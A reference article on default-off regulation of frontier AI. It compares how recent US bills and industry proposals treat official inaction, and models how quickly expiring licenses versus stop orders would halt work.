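# Default-off rules for frontier AI: permission that lapses unless it is renewed

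## What it means for AI development to be off by default

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models using very large numbers of specialised chips. Most law that affects this work is default-on, meaning that the work may continue until someone with the authority to stop it orders a stop. Under a default-off rule, the work must stop unless an authority acts to permit it. The two kinds of rule differ most when officials do nothing, whether because they disagree, lack staff or have not noticed a problem. Their inaction halts the work only under a default-off rule.

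Default-off rules are common outside AI. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, or a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for applying this arrangement, which it calls approval regulation, to AI. Under approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without explicit approval from a regulator, who decides based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

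### Training, internal use and release

A rule can apply to any step in building a frontier model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the process into hardware, training and deployment. A developer first buys or rents a cluster of thousands of chips. Training starts with random weights, which are the model's internal numbers, and the chips adjust them by processing enormous amounts of data until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. The finished weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the training.

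The last stage, deployment, includes both releasing a model to customers or the public and putting it to work only for the company's own staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call the second internal deployment and expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. Much of this internal use is AI research: the model writes code, designs experiments and analyses results for its own successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs. They add that internal use shapes which models the public sees later and how soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September in *We Must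 Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, primarily because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

A rule on release alone does not halt development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause keeps new models away from customers, but it does not in itself prevent a company from training them or using them to design better ones. Similarly, Kwon and Casper found that a 2025 US federal bill directs evaluators to look for loss-of-control scenarios, but its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases a system externally. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that a license for deployment alone may also be inadequate because outsiders can steal a model, or insiders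 can leak it, before any release.

A rule that restricts only training can also do little to delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that delaying one pretraining run (the long first phase of training) by six weeks, while other research continues, would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He suspects the forecasting model slightly understates this delay. A 14-day wait before each new model may assist AI research would set back the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if the company maintained the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. These figures come from one group's forecasting model and carry wide uncertainty. It is still plausible that the wait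 before research use would cause the longer delay, because a company's existing models can continue doing research while the next training run is on hold.

Regulators could require permission at every stage. Smith imagines Microsoft holding a license for its data centers, and OpenAI holding one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring permission for training a model, releasing its weights and giving access through an API, the interface that outside software uses to call a model. Neither scheme requires separate permission for internal use, where the acceleration that worries Amodei takes place.

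### Who must act and who must supply the evidence

A rule can assign the burden of action and the burden of proof separately, though people often confuse them. The burden of action falls on whoever must act to change what happens, and the burden of proof falls on whoever must supply the evidence. A city that inspects restaurants could combine the two burdens in four ways.

| | The inspector must supply the evidence | The owner must supply the evidence |
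|---|---|---|
| Default-on | The restaurant stays open unless the inspector finds a hazard and orders it shut. | The owner files a hygiene report each year, and the restaurant stays open unless the inspector rejects it. |
| Default-off | The restaurant stays shut until the inspector has tested the kitchen and signed a permit. | The restaurant stays shut until the owner has sent in test results and the inspector has signed a permit. |

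If the inspector falls ill for a year, both restaurants in the top row keep serving food and both in the bottom row stay shut, regardless of who had to supply the evidence.

An AI law can demand extensive evidence and still be default-on. It could require a developer to write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) but let the developer proceed before anyone has read it. A framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed comes close to this. Its main provision is a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. But the center cannot block the release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model without the evaluation. The requirement's force therefore depends on whether the center has enough staff and tools to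 finish on time.

### Permission, expiry and waiting

Default-off rules come in three basic forms. The simplest is positive permission, which requires the developer to get express approval before a defined step. For training, the usual trigger is a threshold of computing power, because a developer can estimate how much computing a run will use before there is a model to test. The scheme in *Certified Safe* draws mainly on the FAA's procedure for aircraft.

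1. A firm that plans a run above the threshold applies for a Training Authorization. The application describes the model, the training timeline and the expected growth in capabilities, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures. Without the authorization the run may not begin.
2. While the regulator monitors training, it lists the requirements that the model must meet for legal deployment, and the firm plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
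3. After training, the firm performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out the conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The proposal has two acknowledged weaknesses. A computing threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models, and a firm might deploy a model without approval, for instance internally. A government could adopt the scheme in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes risk assessments and pre-approvals as possible next steps for domestic rules that already use computing thresholds.

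Positive permission prevents a run from starting until the regulator approves it, but it does not automatically stop an approved run if a danger appears halfway through. Someone must notice the danger and revoke the approval, so the rule has become default-on. The same is true of Smith's suggestion of a single license, which a developer obtains before starting and keeps by meeting conditions throughout, because a breach of those conditions has no effect until an official acts on it.

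An expiring license, or sunset license, closes that gap by ending on a fixed date, or after a fixed amount of computing, unless the authority renews it. A license lapses when it ends because nobody renewed it. A lapse involves no finding of danger and no accusation against the developer, so work can stop without officials agreeing on whether a model is dangerous. How much protection this gives depends on how the authority treats renewal. Under routine renewal, officials extend the license as a matter of course without making a real decision about the risk. The opposite failure is a false stop, in which inaction or a backlog halts work that was acceptably safe. Some legal systems guard against false stops with a timely-renewal rule, which keeps an old license in force while a renewal application is pending. For frontier AI, that rule would undo much of the purpose of expiring licenses, because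 work would again continue when the regulator failed to answer.

The third form is the waiting period, which forbids a step for a fixed time and then allows it unless an authority objects. US drug law once worked this way. A 1938 statute required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject the drug. In 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and let the agency require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

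Waiting periods have lately attracted attention in AI because they can apply to a company's internal use of its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed a "speed limit" among five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter rule, under which only models whose training ended at least nine months earlier, as a first guess, could assist AI research. The public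 would then probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. A waiting period gives officials time to examine a model but doesn't require them to make a decision, and if they do nothing, the company may go ahead when the period ends.

### Why a halt may come too late

The drug law of 1938 was a response to a dangerous medicine that was stopped too late. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. A month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an American Medical Association laboratory found that the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished.

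A reactive halt of this sort has four stages: detection, deliberation, an order and compliance. The harmful activity can continue through all of them. Deliberation took little time in 1937 because the evidence was a bottle containing a known poison. Each stage looks harder for frontier AI.

Detection is harder for internal use because it produces few outside signals. Customers and independent researchers can report what a released model does, but Kwon and Casper stress that regulators have no independent way of knowing which internal systems exist or what they can do. The deliberation delay, the time between the authorities seeing a danger and deciding to stop the work, is likely to be the longest. Ambiguous evidence stretches it, since experts can disagree in good faith over whether a test result shows a dangerous ability. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time there is consensus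 that AI has reached a given milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. An order to stop then requires legal power and a fair procedure. Amodei wants government to be able to block training and internal use, but through a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary decisions, and such a process takes time. Compliance means that the company stops the run or withdraws the model and that someone checks. Offline licensing could shorten this last stage. It is a chip design in which the processor works only within an allowance set by a signed license and stops when the allowance runs out.

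The worry is that AI progress could outrun the sum of the four. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which is that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Its main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. If progress is several years slower, a reactive halt might be quick enough, and the case for reversing the default would be weaker.

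When a license lapses, the first three stages are unnecessary and only compliance remains. Officials still have to deliberate, but they do so before renewal, and the work stops if they run out of time. Under a default-off rule, failure to agree results in a halt (the "reversion outcome"), so those who want the work to continue have a reason to settle on terms. But if a danger emerges the day after a renewal, officials must still order a reactive halt or wait for the license to end, and a longer license can mean a longer wait.

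The drawback is that safe and useful work can stop just because the office handling renewals is slow. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The merits of default-off rules therefore depend on whether the reversal removes the deliberation delay or the delay returns in another form, such as renewals that nobody examines. They also depend on how much the rules would weaken legal stability, reduce investment and provoke opposition from the industry.

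## How current AI bills and proposals treat official silence

The AI bills and proposals of the past two years can be divided by whether they let work go on if the authority does nothing. This tends to depend on one operative clause rather than on how strict the text looks overall. A bill can create a new office, require tests and set prison terms for offenders, and still allow a release that no official has examined.

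### A pause that lasts until a new department is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) comes closest to a full default-off rule. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No official could license such a system, so official silence would not affect the ban.

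The bill would impose a pause on other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

Official inaction would therefore keep the work stopped, possibly for a long time. The sponsors' summary gives the pause no end date and no fallback if the department never opens. A later Congress could refuse to fund the department, or the Senate could decline to confirm its head, and either would prolong the pause without a vote to extend it. "Fully staffed" is also a hard condition to meet. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so someone would have to decide whether a department with, for example, four-fifths of its posts filled was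 ready.

Industries usually have little reason to campaign for a large, well-funded regulator, but AI companies would under this bill, because their work could not restart without one. They would also have reason to press for quick and lenient rules, while people who want the pause to continue would have reason to slow the department's hiring. Because the pause covers every system above the threshold, even safe ones, a slow start at the department would cause false stops across the industry.

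Companies could get permission only after the pause ended. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The two accounts are consistent if the charter is for the company and the approval is for the model, and the sponsors do mention "model review processes" as well as rules.

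The sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date for either. If neither expires, the bill would be default-off for a company's entry into the field and for each new deployment, but mostly default-on after that. National bank charters work similarly. A new bank cannot open without one, but it then keeps the charter until a regulator takes it away. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. But if a chartered company found that a model was unexpectedly good at designing its own successor, the company's work would continue until someone intervened.

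A person who violated or tried to circumvent the bill's pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature.

### A testing program that nobody has to pass

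The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, resembles a default-off rule at first reading because section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with section 4(a). The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause.

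Section 4(a) requires only that the developer participate in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over material the department requests, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. The program must give the developer a formal report on the risks it finds, but the bill attaches no consequence to a bad report and sets no deadline for testing. A developer that has joined the program and answered every request may therefore release a model without the department's approval, even if the department has not tested it or has tested it and considers it dangerous.

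The department could still delay a release by requesting material, because a developer that has not yet supplied it is out of compliance and may not deploy. A long series of requests could hold a model back for months. But each request is an official act, and if the department makes none, the release goes ahead.

The Secretary of Energy must set up the program within 90 days of the law's enactment, but the text does not make clear what happens if the Secretary fails to do so. Read literally, it would bar all developers from deploying, because none could participate in the program. A court might well hold instead that nobody can break a duty to join a program that does not exist, in which case the restriction would not apply.

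The same difficulty arises when the program ends, which under section 5(d) happens seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. Unlike an expiring license, this sunset clause ends the oversight, including the testing, rather than the permission. The ban in section 4(b) has no sunset, so the law, read literally, could make all deployment of advanced systems illegal in the eighth year. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended that. A lapse would more probably return developers to their position before the law.

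The bill also covers only part of a company's internal work. It defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so a company may use a model internally without meeting the condition in section 4(b). But the definition of a covered developer includes someone who takes steps to begin a training run, so the department could probably demand information about a model still in training, though it could not halt the run. Refusing to provide the information would cost the developer at least $1 million a day.

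The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require Congress to pass another law before a licensing system could begin. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that covers certification procedures and licensing requirements, and must then update it every year. If Congress ignored the plan, the bill's weaker arrangement would continue until its seven years ran out.

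### Ninety days in which nothing forbids release

An earlier Senate bill would have given officials more power but relied just as heavily on their using it. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024, and it died about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by an official who could prohibit a release. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations.

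Section 8(d) requires a developer, before release, to evaluate the model with a test the office has designed, notify the office in writing and submit the results. The developer does not have to wait for a reply. Under section 5(d), the head of the office "may initiate a review", which must finish within 90 days of the office's accepting the notice. If the review finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, section 5(e) lets the head of the office prohibit deployment.

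Suppose a developer files its notice on 1 March and the office accepts it on 15 March. If the office decides to start a review, it has until mid-June to complete it. Section 9(a) bars only models that the office has already prohibited, so no express provision stops the developer from releasing the model on 2 March. The bill's definition of deployment includes open-source release, in which anyone can download the weights, and a prohibition in June could not recall copies already downloaded.

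A developer might still choose to wait, since releasing a model during a review would make a prohibition more likely, and knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison. The Secretary of Commerce could also have closed part of the gap by using Section 8(e), which allowed regulations on timelines, to require notice 90 days before release. This would have created a waiting period like the one in the 1938 drug law.

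Other kinds of delay would also have favored release. The office had a year to design its evaluation, and developers could not run it until it existed. The power to prohibit a model also depended on the head of the office informing the developer within five days of completing the review. On the plain wording, notice sent on the sixth day would have been too late to prohibit the model on the basis of that review, even if the review had found a serious danger.

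A developer whose model the office had prohibited could request another review, which the office had to complete within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had the same time to decide. The bill did not lift the prohibition if either deadline passed without a decision, whereas the office's inaction on a new model would have allowed its release.

A small change to section 9(a) would have reversed the default by barring every covered model that the office had *not approved*, instead of every one it had prohibited. The office could then have used the same staff, tests and 90-day review to run a system of positive permission. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed has the opposite weakness, because it makes the developer wait but gives the government no power to block.

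Congress's silence also matters in both Senate bills, because the threshold stays the same unless Congress acts. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. Under the Romney bill, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend changes. As training methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. If Congress does not vote and the threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations, more dangerous models would gradually fall outside both bills.

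### Powers to block and duties to wait

The texts of late 2026 go further than the Senate bills by covering training and internal use, but most still need an official to act. Anthropic's own draft bill, from October 2026, reportedly lets a court block a model only if it poses an imminent, catastrophic risk. If nobody sued, the company could proceed, and anyone who did sue would have to prove that the risk was both imminent and catastrophic. This standard also fits poorly with gradual risks. For example, if each model in a series is somewhat better at AI research than the last, there may be no single model that looks like an imminent catastrophe.

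Amodei's outline of November 2026 would give government more power to intervene. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Government could then block a release or an internal training run, even without an imminent risk. Companies would also have to assess the risks of a frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally. Much of the burden of proof would therefore fall on the company, but once it had filed its assessment, it could start training unless an agency stopped it.

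Parekh describes the testing and pacing principles together as "something close to a license to train". A company that expects a refusal may find the principles similar to a license. But they differ if the agency is short of staff, because the company would have to wait for an answer only under a license.

The pacing principle could move the outline closer to a license. Amodei had previously suggested two ways to slow the frontier: limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, or blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, which a qualified agency would administer. A legislature could write that preference into law in two ways:

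- The agency may block any model that passes the threshold without adequate safeguards. If the agency does nothing, the work continues.
- No company may take a model past the threshold until the agency has confirmed the safeguards. If the agency does nothing, the work stops at the threshold.

The second version is harder to apply to training, because the company can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do before a run begins. The law would have to rely on those forecasts or require the company to pause and test the model at set points during the run. Without these tests, a model could pass the threshold before anyone knew that permission was needed.

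The outline sets a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. The wait can begin without an official decision, but someone must first decide that the model is "significantly more capable". If the company alone makes that judgment, an optimistic reading of its test results could keep the wait from ever starting.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. After training a model that "advances the frontier," the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that safety and security research can use the new model immediately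 and that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait ends without any authority having to act, and no authority can object if Anthropic shortens it.

The company has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz reports that the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve alignment work, that no security incident prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay does halt one part of development, but the company imposed it and controls when it ends.

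Two further provisions in the outline affect what official silence would mean. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses this passage. A state could then require prior approval even though Washington did not. If federal law displaced state rules, an idle federal agency could leave a model without effective review anywhere in the country. Amodei also argues that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A company that released a model because an agency had failed to object could then still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. That gives it a reason to be careful when officials are inattentive, but only if it expects the harm to be traceable and the damages to be large enough to matter.

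Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has circulated a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that takes a different approach. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists defined terms that include "frontier AI framework", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". These terms mostly concern reporting and auditing. A regulator can learn much more about a model from an auditor's report, but the report holds up a release only if another provision requires a favorable report before release.

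### Limits that hold until someone raises them

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a proposal with the opposite default on the same day as Amodei's outline. They call for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards adequate. Without that proof, the limits stay where they are, so the proposal is in form a default-off rule for each further step in capability.

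Parekh points out that OpenAI's proposal names no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Developers would have to agree on where the limits lie and who judges whether safeguards are adequate. A company that disagreed with the judgment could pass the limit and break only a promise. The proposal's default is stricter than the one in Amodei's outline, but it does less to hold companies to that default.

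An international agreement could supply some of the missing authority. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from superintelligence, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. The parties would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. The restrictions are meant to last until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so they would stay in force during any disagreement over whether it can.

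The parties could still undo the treaty by withdrawing or refusing inspections. An international body's inaction keeps a ban in place only while each major government enforces it at home. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes domestic control through licensing, under which the ban would also stay in place if national officials did nothing.

### When a power to stop becomes a need to ask

Governments can also require something like prior approval without passing an AI licensing law. In June 2026 the US government used export controls on Anthropic's models. Export law already contains a default-off rule, since a company may not send an item that needs an export license abroad until officials grant one. The government can also add items to the controlled list by regulation, without a new statute from Congress.

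A power to stop releases starts out as default-on for most models, because officials must first decide to impose a control. Once they have shown that they will use it, the power begins to work like a requirement for permission. A company preparing its next release has good reason to show officials the model in advance and wait for a sign that they will not object. If they take a month to reply, the company may hold the model for a month, although no law requires it to.

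This gives the public some of the protection of a default-off rule, at least against releases by companies that fear intervention. It does much less about training and internal use inside the United States. It also lacks things a licensing statute would normally provide, including a published threshold, a deadline for officials and a standard that developers can try to meet. A company could wait for an answer without knowing what evidence it must provide to get one, and a competitor might decide not to ask.

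The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Stage covered | Threshold | Deadline for the authority | Length of permission | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, during the pause | Development | 10²⁵ operations or more | None in the sponsors' summary | No permission available | The work stays stopped. |
| Sanders-Casar bill, after the pause | Building, selling and deployment | 10²⁵ operations or more | None in the sponsors' summary | No expiry in the sponsors' summary | A company without a charter may not start; one with a charter may continue existing work. |
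| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for testing | No expiry, though the testing program ends after seven years | A developer that has cooperated may release. |
| Romney bill | Release | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | 90 days, if a review begins | No expiry | The developer may release; an existing prohibition stays in force. |
| Amodei's power to block | Training and release | Companies at or near the frontier | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | The work goes on. |
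| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | No expiry after the wait | The use may begin when the wait ends. |
| Altman-Brockman proposal | Increases in capability | Limits for developers to agree | None | Until the next limit | The limit stands, but nobody has the power to enforce it. |
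| MIRI draft agreement | Training | More than 10²⁴ operations | None | No permission above the threshold | The ban stays in force while governments enforce it. |

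## How quickly a lapsed permission stops work

An expiring license halts work only on its expiry date, and only if officials do not renew it. If a danger appears the day after a 90-day license begins, the company may carry on for another 89 days. A government with an ordinary power to order a halt could act the same day. Which arrangement is faster depends on how long officials take to decide, and on whether they renew a license that comes up for renewal before they have decided.

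### A model of the delay

The model below is this reference's own illustration. It is not a forecast, and its inputs are invented round numbers.

Let *d* be the deliberation delay in days, and *e* the compliance time, which runs from the decision to the actual halt. Under a default-on rule, the work continues after the danger becomes visible for

*d* + *e* days.

For an expiring license, let *T* be the length of each term and *p* the probability that officials renew despite the danger. If the danger is equally likely to appear on any day of the term, half the term remains on average, which gives a first wait of *T*/2. The work then stops unless officials renew. If they do, it continues for another full term, and they face the same choice again. The chance of at least one mistaken renewal is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on. Adding these chances together gives the average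 number of mistaken renewals, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each one costs *T* days, so the expected time to a halt is

*T*/2 + *T* · *p*/(1 − *p*) + *e* days.

This example assumes a 90-day license and leaves out *e*, which is the same under both rules. If officials never renew despite the danger (*p* = 0), the work stops after 45 days on average. If they renew half the time (*p* = 0.5), they make one mistaken renewal on average and the work stops after 135 days. If they renew 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), they make four on average and the work stops after 405 days.

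If an authority can only order a halt and needs 180 days to decide, the license stops work 135 days sooner on average when *p* = 0, but 225 days later when *p* = 0.8. The two are equally fast at *p* = 0.6. The break-even value of *p* is (2*d* − *T*)/(2*d* + *T*). For a 30-day license it is about 0.85, which leaves officials much more room for error. For a one-year license the formula gives a negative number, because an annual license takes half a year on average to end, slightly longer than the 180-day deliberation, even if officials never renew it by mistake.

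The time until work stops also varies widely around these averages. At *p* = 0.8, there is a 41% chance that the work is still going 360 days after the danger appeared. At *p* = 0.5, the chance is about 6%.

Much therefore depends on *p*, and whatever prolongs deliberation also tends to raise *p*. Suppose officials need 180 days because their experts disagree about an ambiguous test result. When the license ends after 45 days, the experts still disagree, and the law requires a halt unless someone signs a renewal. Signing is easy, and an official who doubts the danger, or fears blame for idling a cluster worth billions of dollars, may renew "for now" while the experts continue. If officials renew more than 60% of the time, the 90-day license stops work more slowly than the power it replaced.

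Under an expiring license, then, officials still need time to deliberate, but the delay now falls in the renewal decision. Even if they are undecided, someone must put their name to letting the work continue. The best evidence of how strongly this requirement affects behavior comes from expiring powers in other fields.

### When the assumptions fail

In the model, danger appears at a random point in the term, but a developer controls its own schedule. If it starts its riskiest step the day after each renewal, nearly the whole term remains when the danger appears, and each average for the 90-day license rises by about 45 days. A developer that doubles its chips can also do twice as much work before a fixed date. A license that ends after a set amount of computing avoids this second problem, because faster work uses up the allowance sooner.

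Another assumption is that *p* stays the same at every renewal. Evidence of a real danger usually accumulates, which should make officials less willing to renew. If *p* is 0.8 at the first renewal, then 0.5, 0.2 and zero at the next three, the average time to a halt is 160 days instead of 405. But *p* could also rise, because officials who have approved the work twice may be reluctant to admit they were wrong.

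Uncertainty about how careful the officials will be also lengthens the expected delay. If half of possible regulators have a *p* of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the average is 0.5. A regulator known to have a *p* of 0.5 would take an expected 135 days to halt the work, but the expected time for this mix is 236 days, because the careless regulators add far more time than the careful ones save.

What officials know matters at least as much. If nobody has noticed the danger, officials under a default-on rule have not begun deliberating. An expiry date gives them an occasion to look, but they will almost certainly renew if their review finds nothing. If the danger is obvious and everyone agrees on it, an order to halt might take a week, and waiting for the license to end would be slower. Expiry helps most when officials can see a possible danger but cannot agree on it.

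A sensible statute would probably also include an emergency suspension power, so that officials could stop the work before a term ends. The work would then stop at the next refused renewal or at the end of the 180-day deliberation, whichever came first. In the first 90 days after the danger appears, the work runs for an average of 45(1 + *p*) days. With probability *p*, it is still running after those 90 days, and it then runs for the same average time over the next 90. The average total is therefore 45(1 + *p*)² days, which is 45 days at *p* = 0, 101 at *p* = 0.5 and 146 at *p* = 0.8.

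On these numbers, adding expiry dates to a suspension power never makes the halt slower. That assumes officials deliberate at the same speed after renewing a license, which they might not. An agency that approved the work last month would have trouble explaining to a court why it had become an emergency, and staff who handle renewals have less time to prepare suspensions. Officials might also put off a hard decision because the license will soon end anyway.

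### The cost of short terms

For any fixed *p*, a shorter term brings a faster halt. But it also means more renewal reviews, 365/*T* a year, and officials can miss any of them through illness, backlog or a budget dispute. If *q* is the chance that they miss a renewal, a developer whose work is acceptably safe will face an average of *q* · 365/*T* false stops a year. The table uses a *q* of 2%, again only as an illustration.

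| Length of term | Average days to a halt, *p* = 0.5 | Average days to a halt, *p* = 0.8 | Reviews per developer per year | False stops per developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 | 63 | 26 | 0.52 |
| 30 days | 45 | 135 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 90 days | 135 | 405 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 365 days | 548 | 1,643 | 1 | 0.02 |

Each developer would suffer a false stop about every two years with 14-day terms and about every twelve years with 90-day terms. The formula counts stops but not how long they last. An official can correct a forgotten signature the next morning, but a government shutdown could leave a license unsigned for weeks.

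The table holds *p* and *q* constant as the term shrinks, which probably makes short terms look better than they are. Six developers with one license each would need about 24 reviews a year under 90-day terms and 73 under 30-day terms. Unless the office also tripled its staff, it would have to spend less time on each review, which raises *p*, or leave some applications unanswered, which raises *q*. If moving from 90 to 30 days pushed *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, the average time to a halt would be unchanged at 135 days. Developers would also face three times as many false stops, even if *q* did not rise.

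When a review takes longer than the license term, a company can't avoid a gap even by applying as early as possible. If the license lasts 90 days and a review takes 120, a company that applies on the first day of its term gets its answer 30 days after the license ends. Under a strict rule, it would be idle for 30 days in every 120, however safe its work was. Its evidence would also be four months old by then, and might describe a model that has since changed a lot. Applying later with fresher evidence would make the halt longer.

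The alternative is a timely-renewal rule, which would extend each license until its review ended, restoring the default-on rule. More staff would help if applications were waiting in a queue, but not if the tests themselves took 120 days. A legislature could limit the problem by requiring a full review once a year and a short check for changes in between. Otherwise, the term must be at least as long as a serious review. If that review takes 180 days, the term must be at least 180 days, and the average wait for expiry is at least 90 days even when officials make no mistakes.

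### Permission before a threshold

Slow deliberation does much less harm before the work starts than after. If a company needs explicit permission for a training run above 10²⁶ operations and officials take 180 days to answer, the run begins 180 days late, and the model that worries them does not exist in the meantime. The delay harms the developer and those who would have benefited from the model. This advantage ends once officials approve the run.

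OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a hold of this kind that the company imposed on itself. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It then resumed that work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It used smaller training runs to study the models' behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Because the large run could do no damage while on hold, OpenAI had no deadline for deciding whether to start it.

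AI progress can continue through smaller runs that stay below the threshold, a weakness that also affects the two Senate bills. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that models AI progress, measures capability by "effective" computing, which depends on both the number of operations and the efficiency of the software. Both tend to grow exponentially. If software efficiency tripled in a year, a developer could stay just under 10²⁶ operations and still train a model that would have needed almost three times as many operations a year earlier. A developer might also improve an existing model through several runs that each fall below the threshold, unless the rule adds them together.

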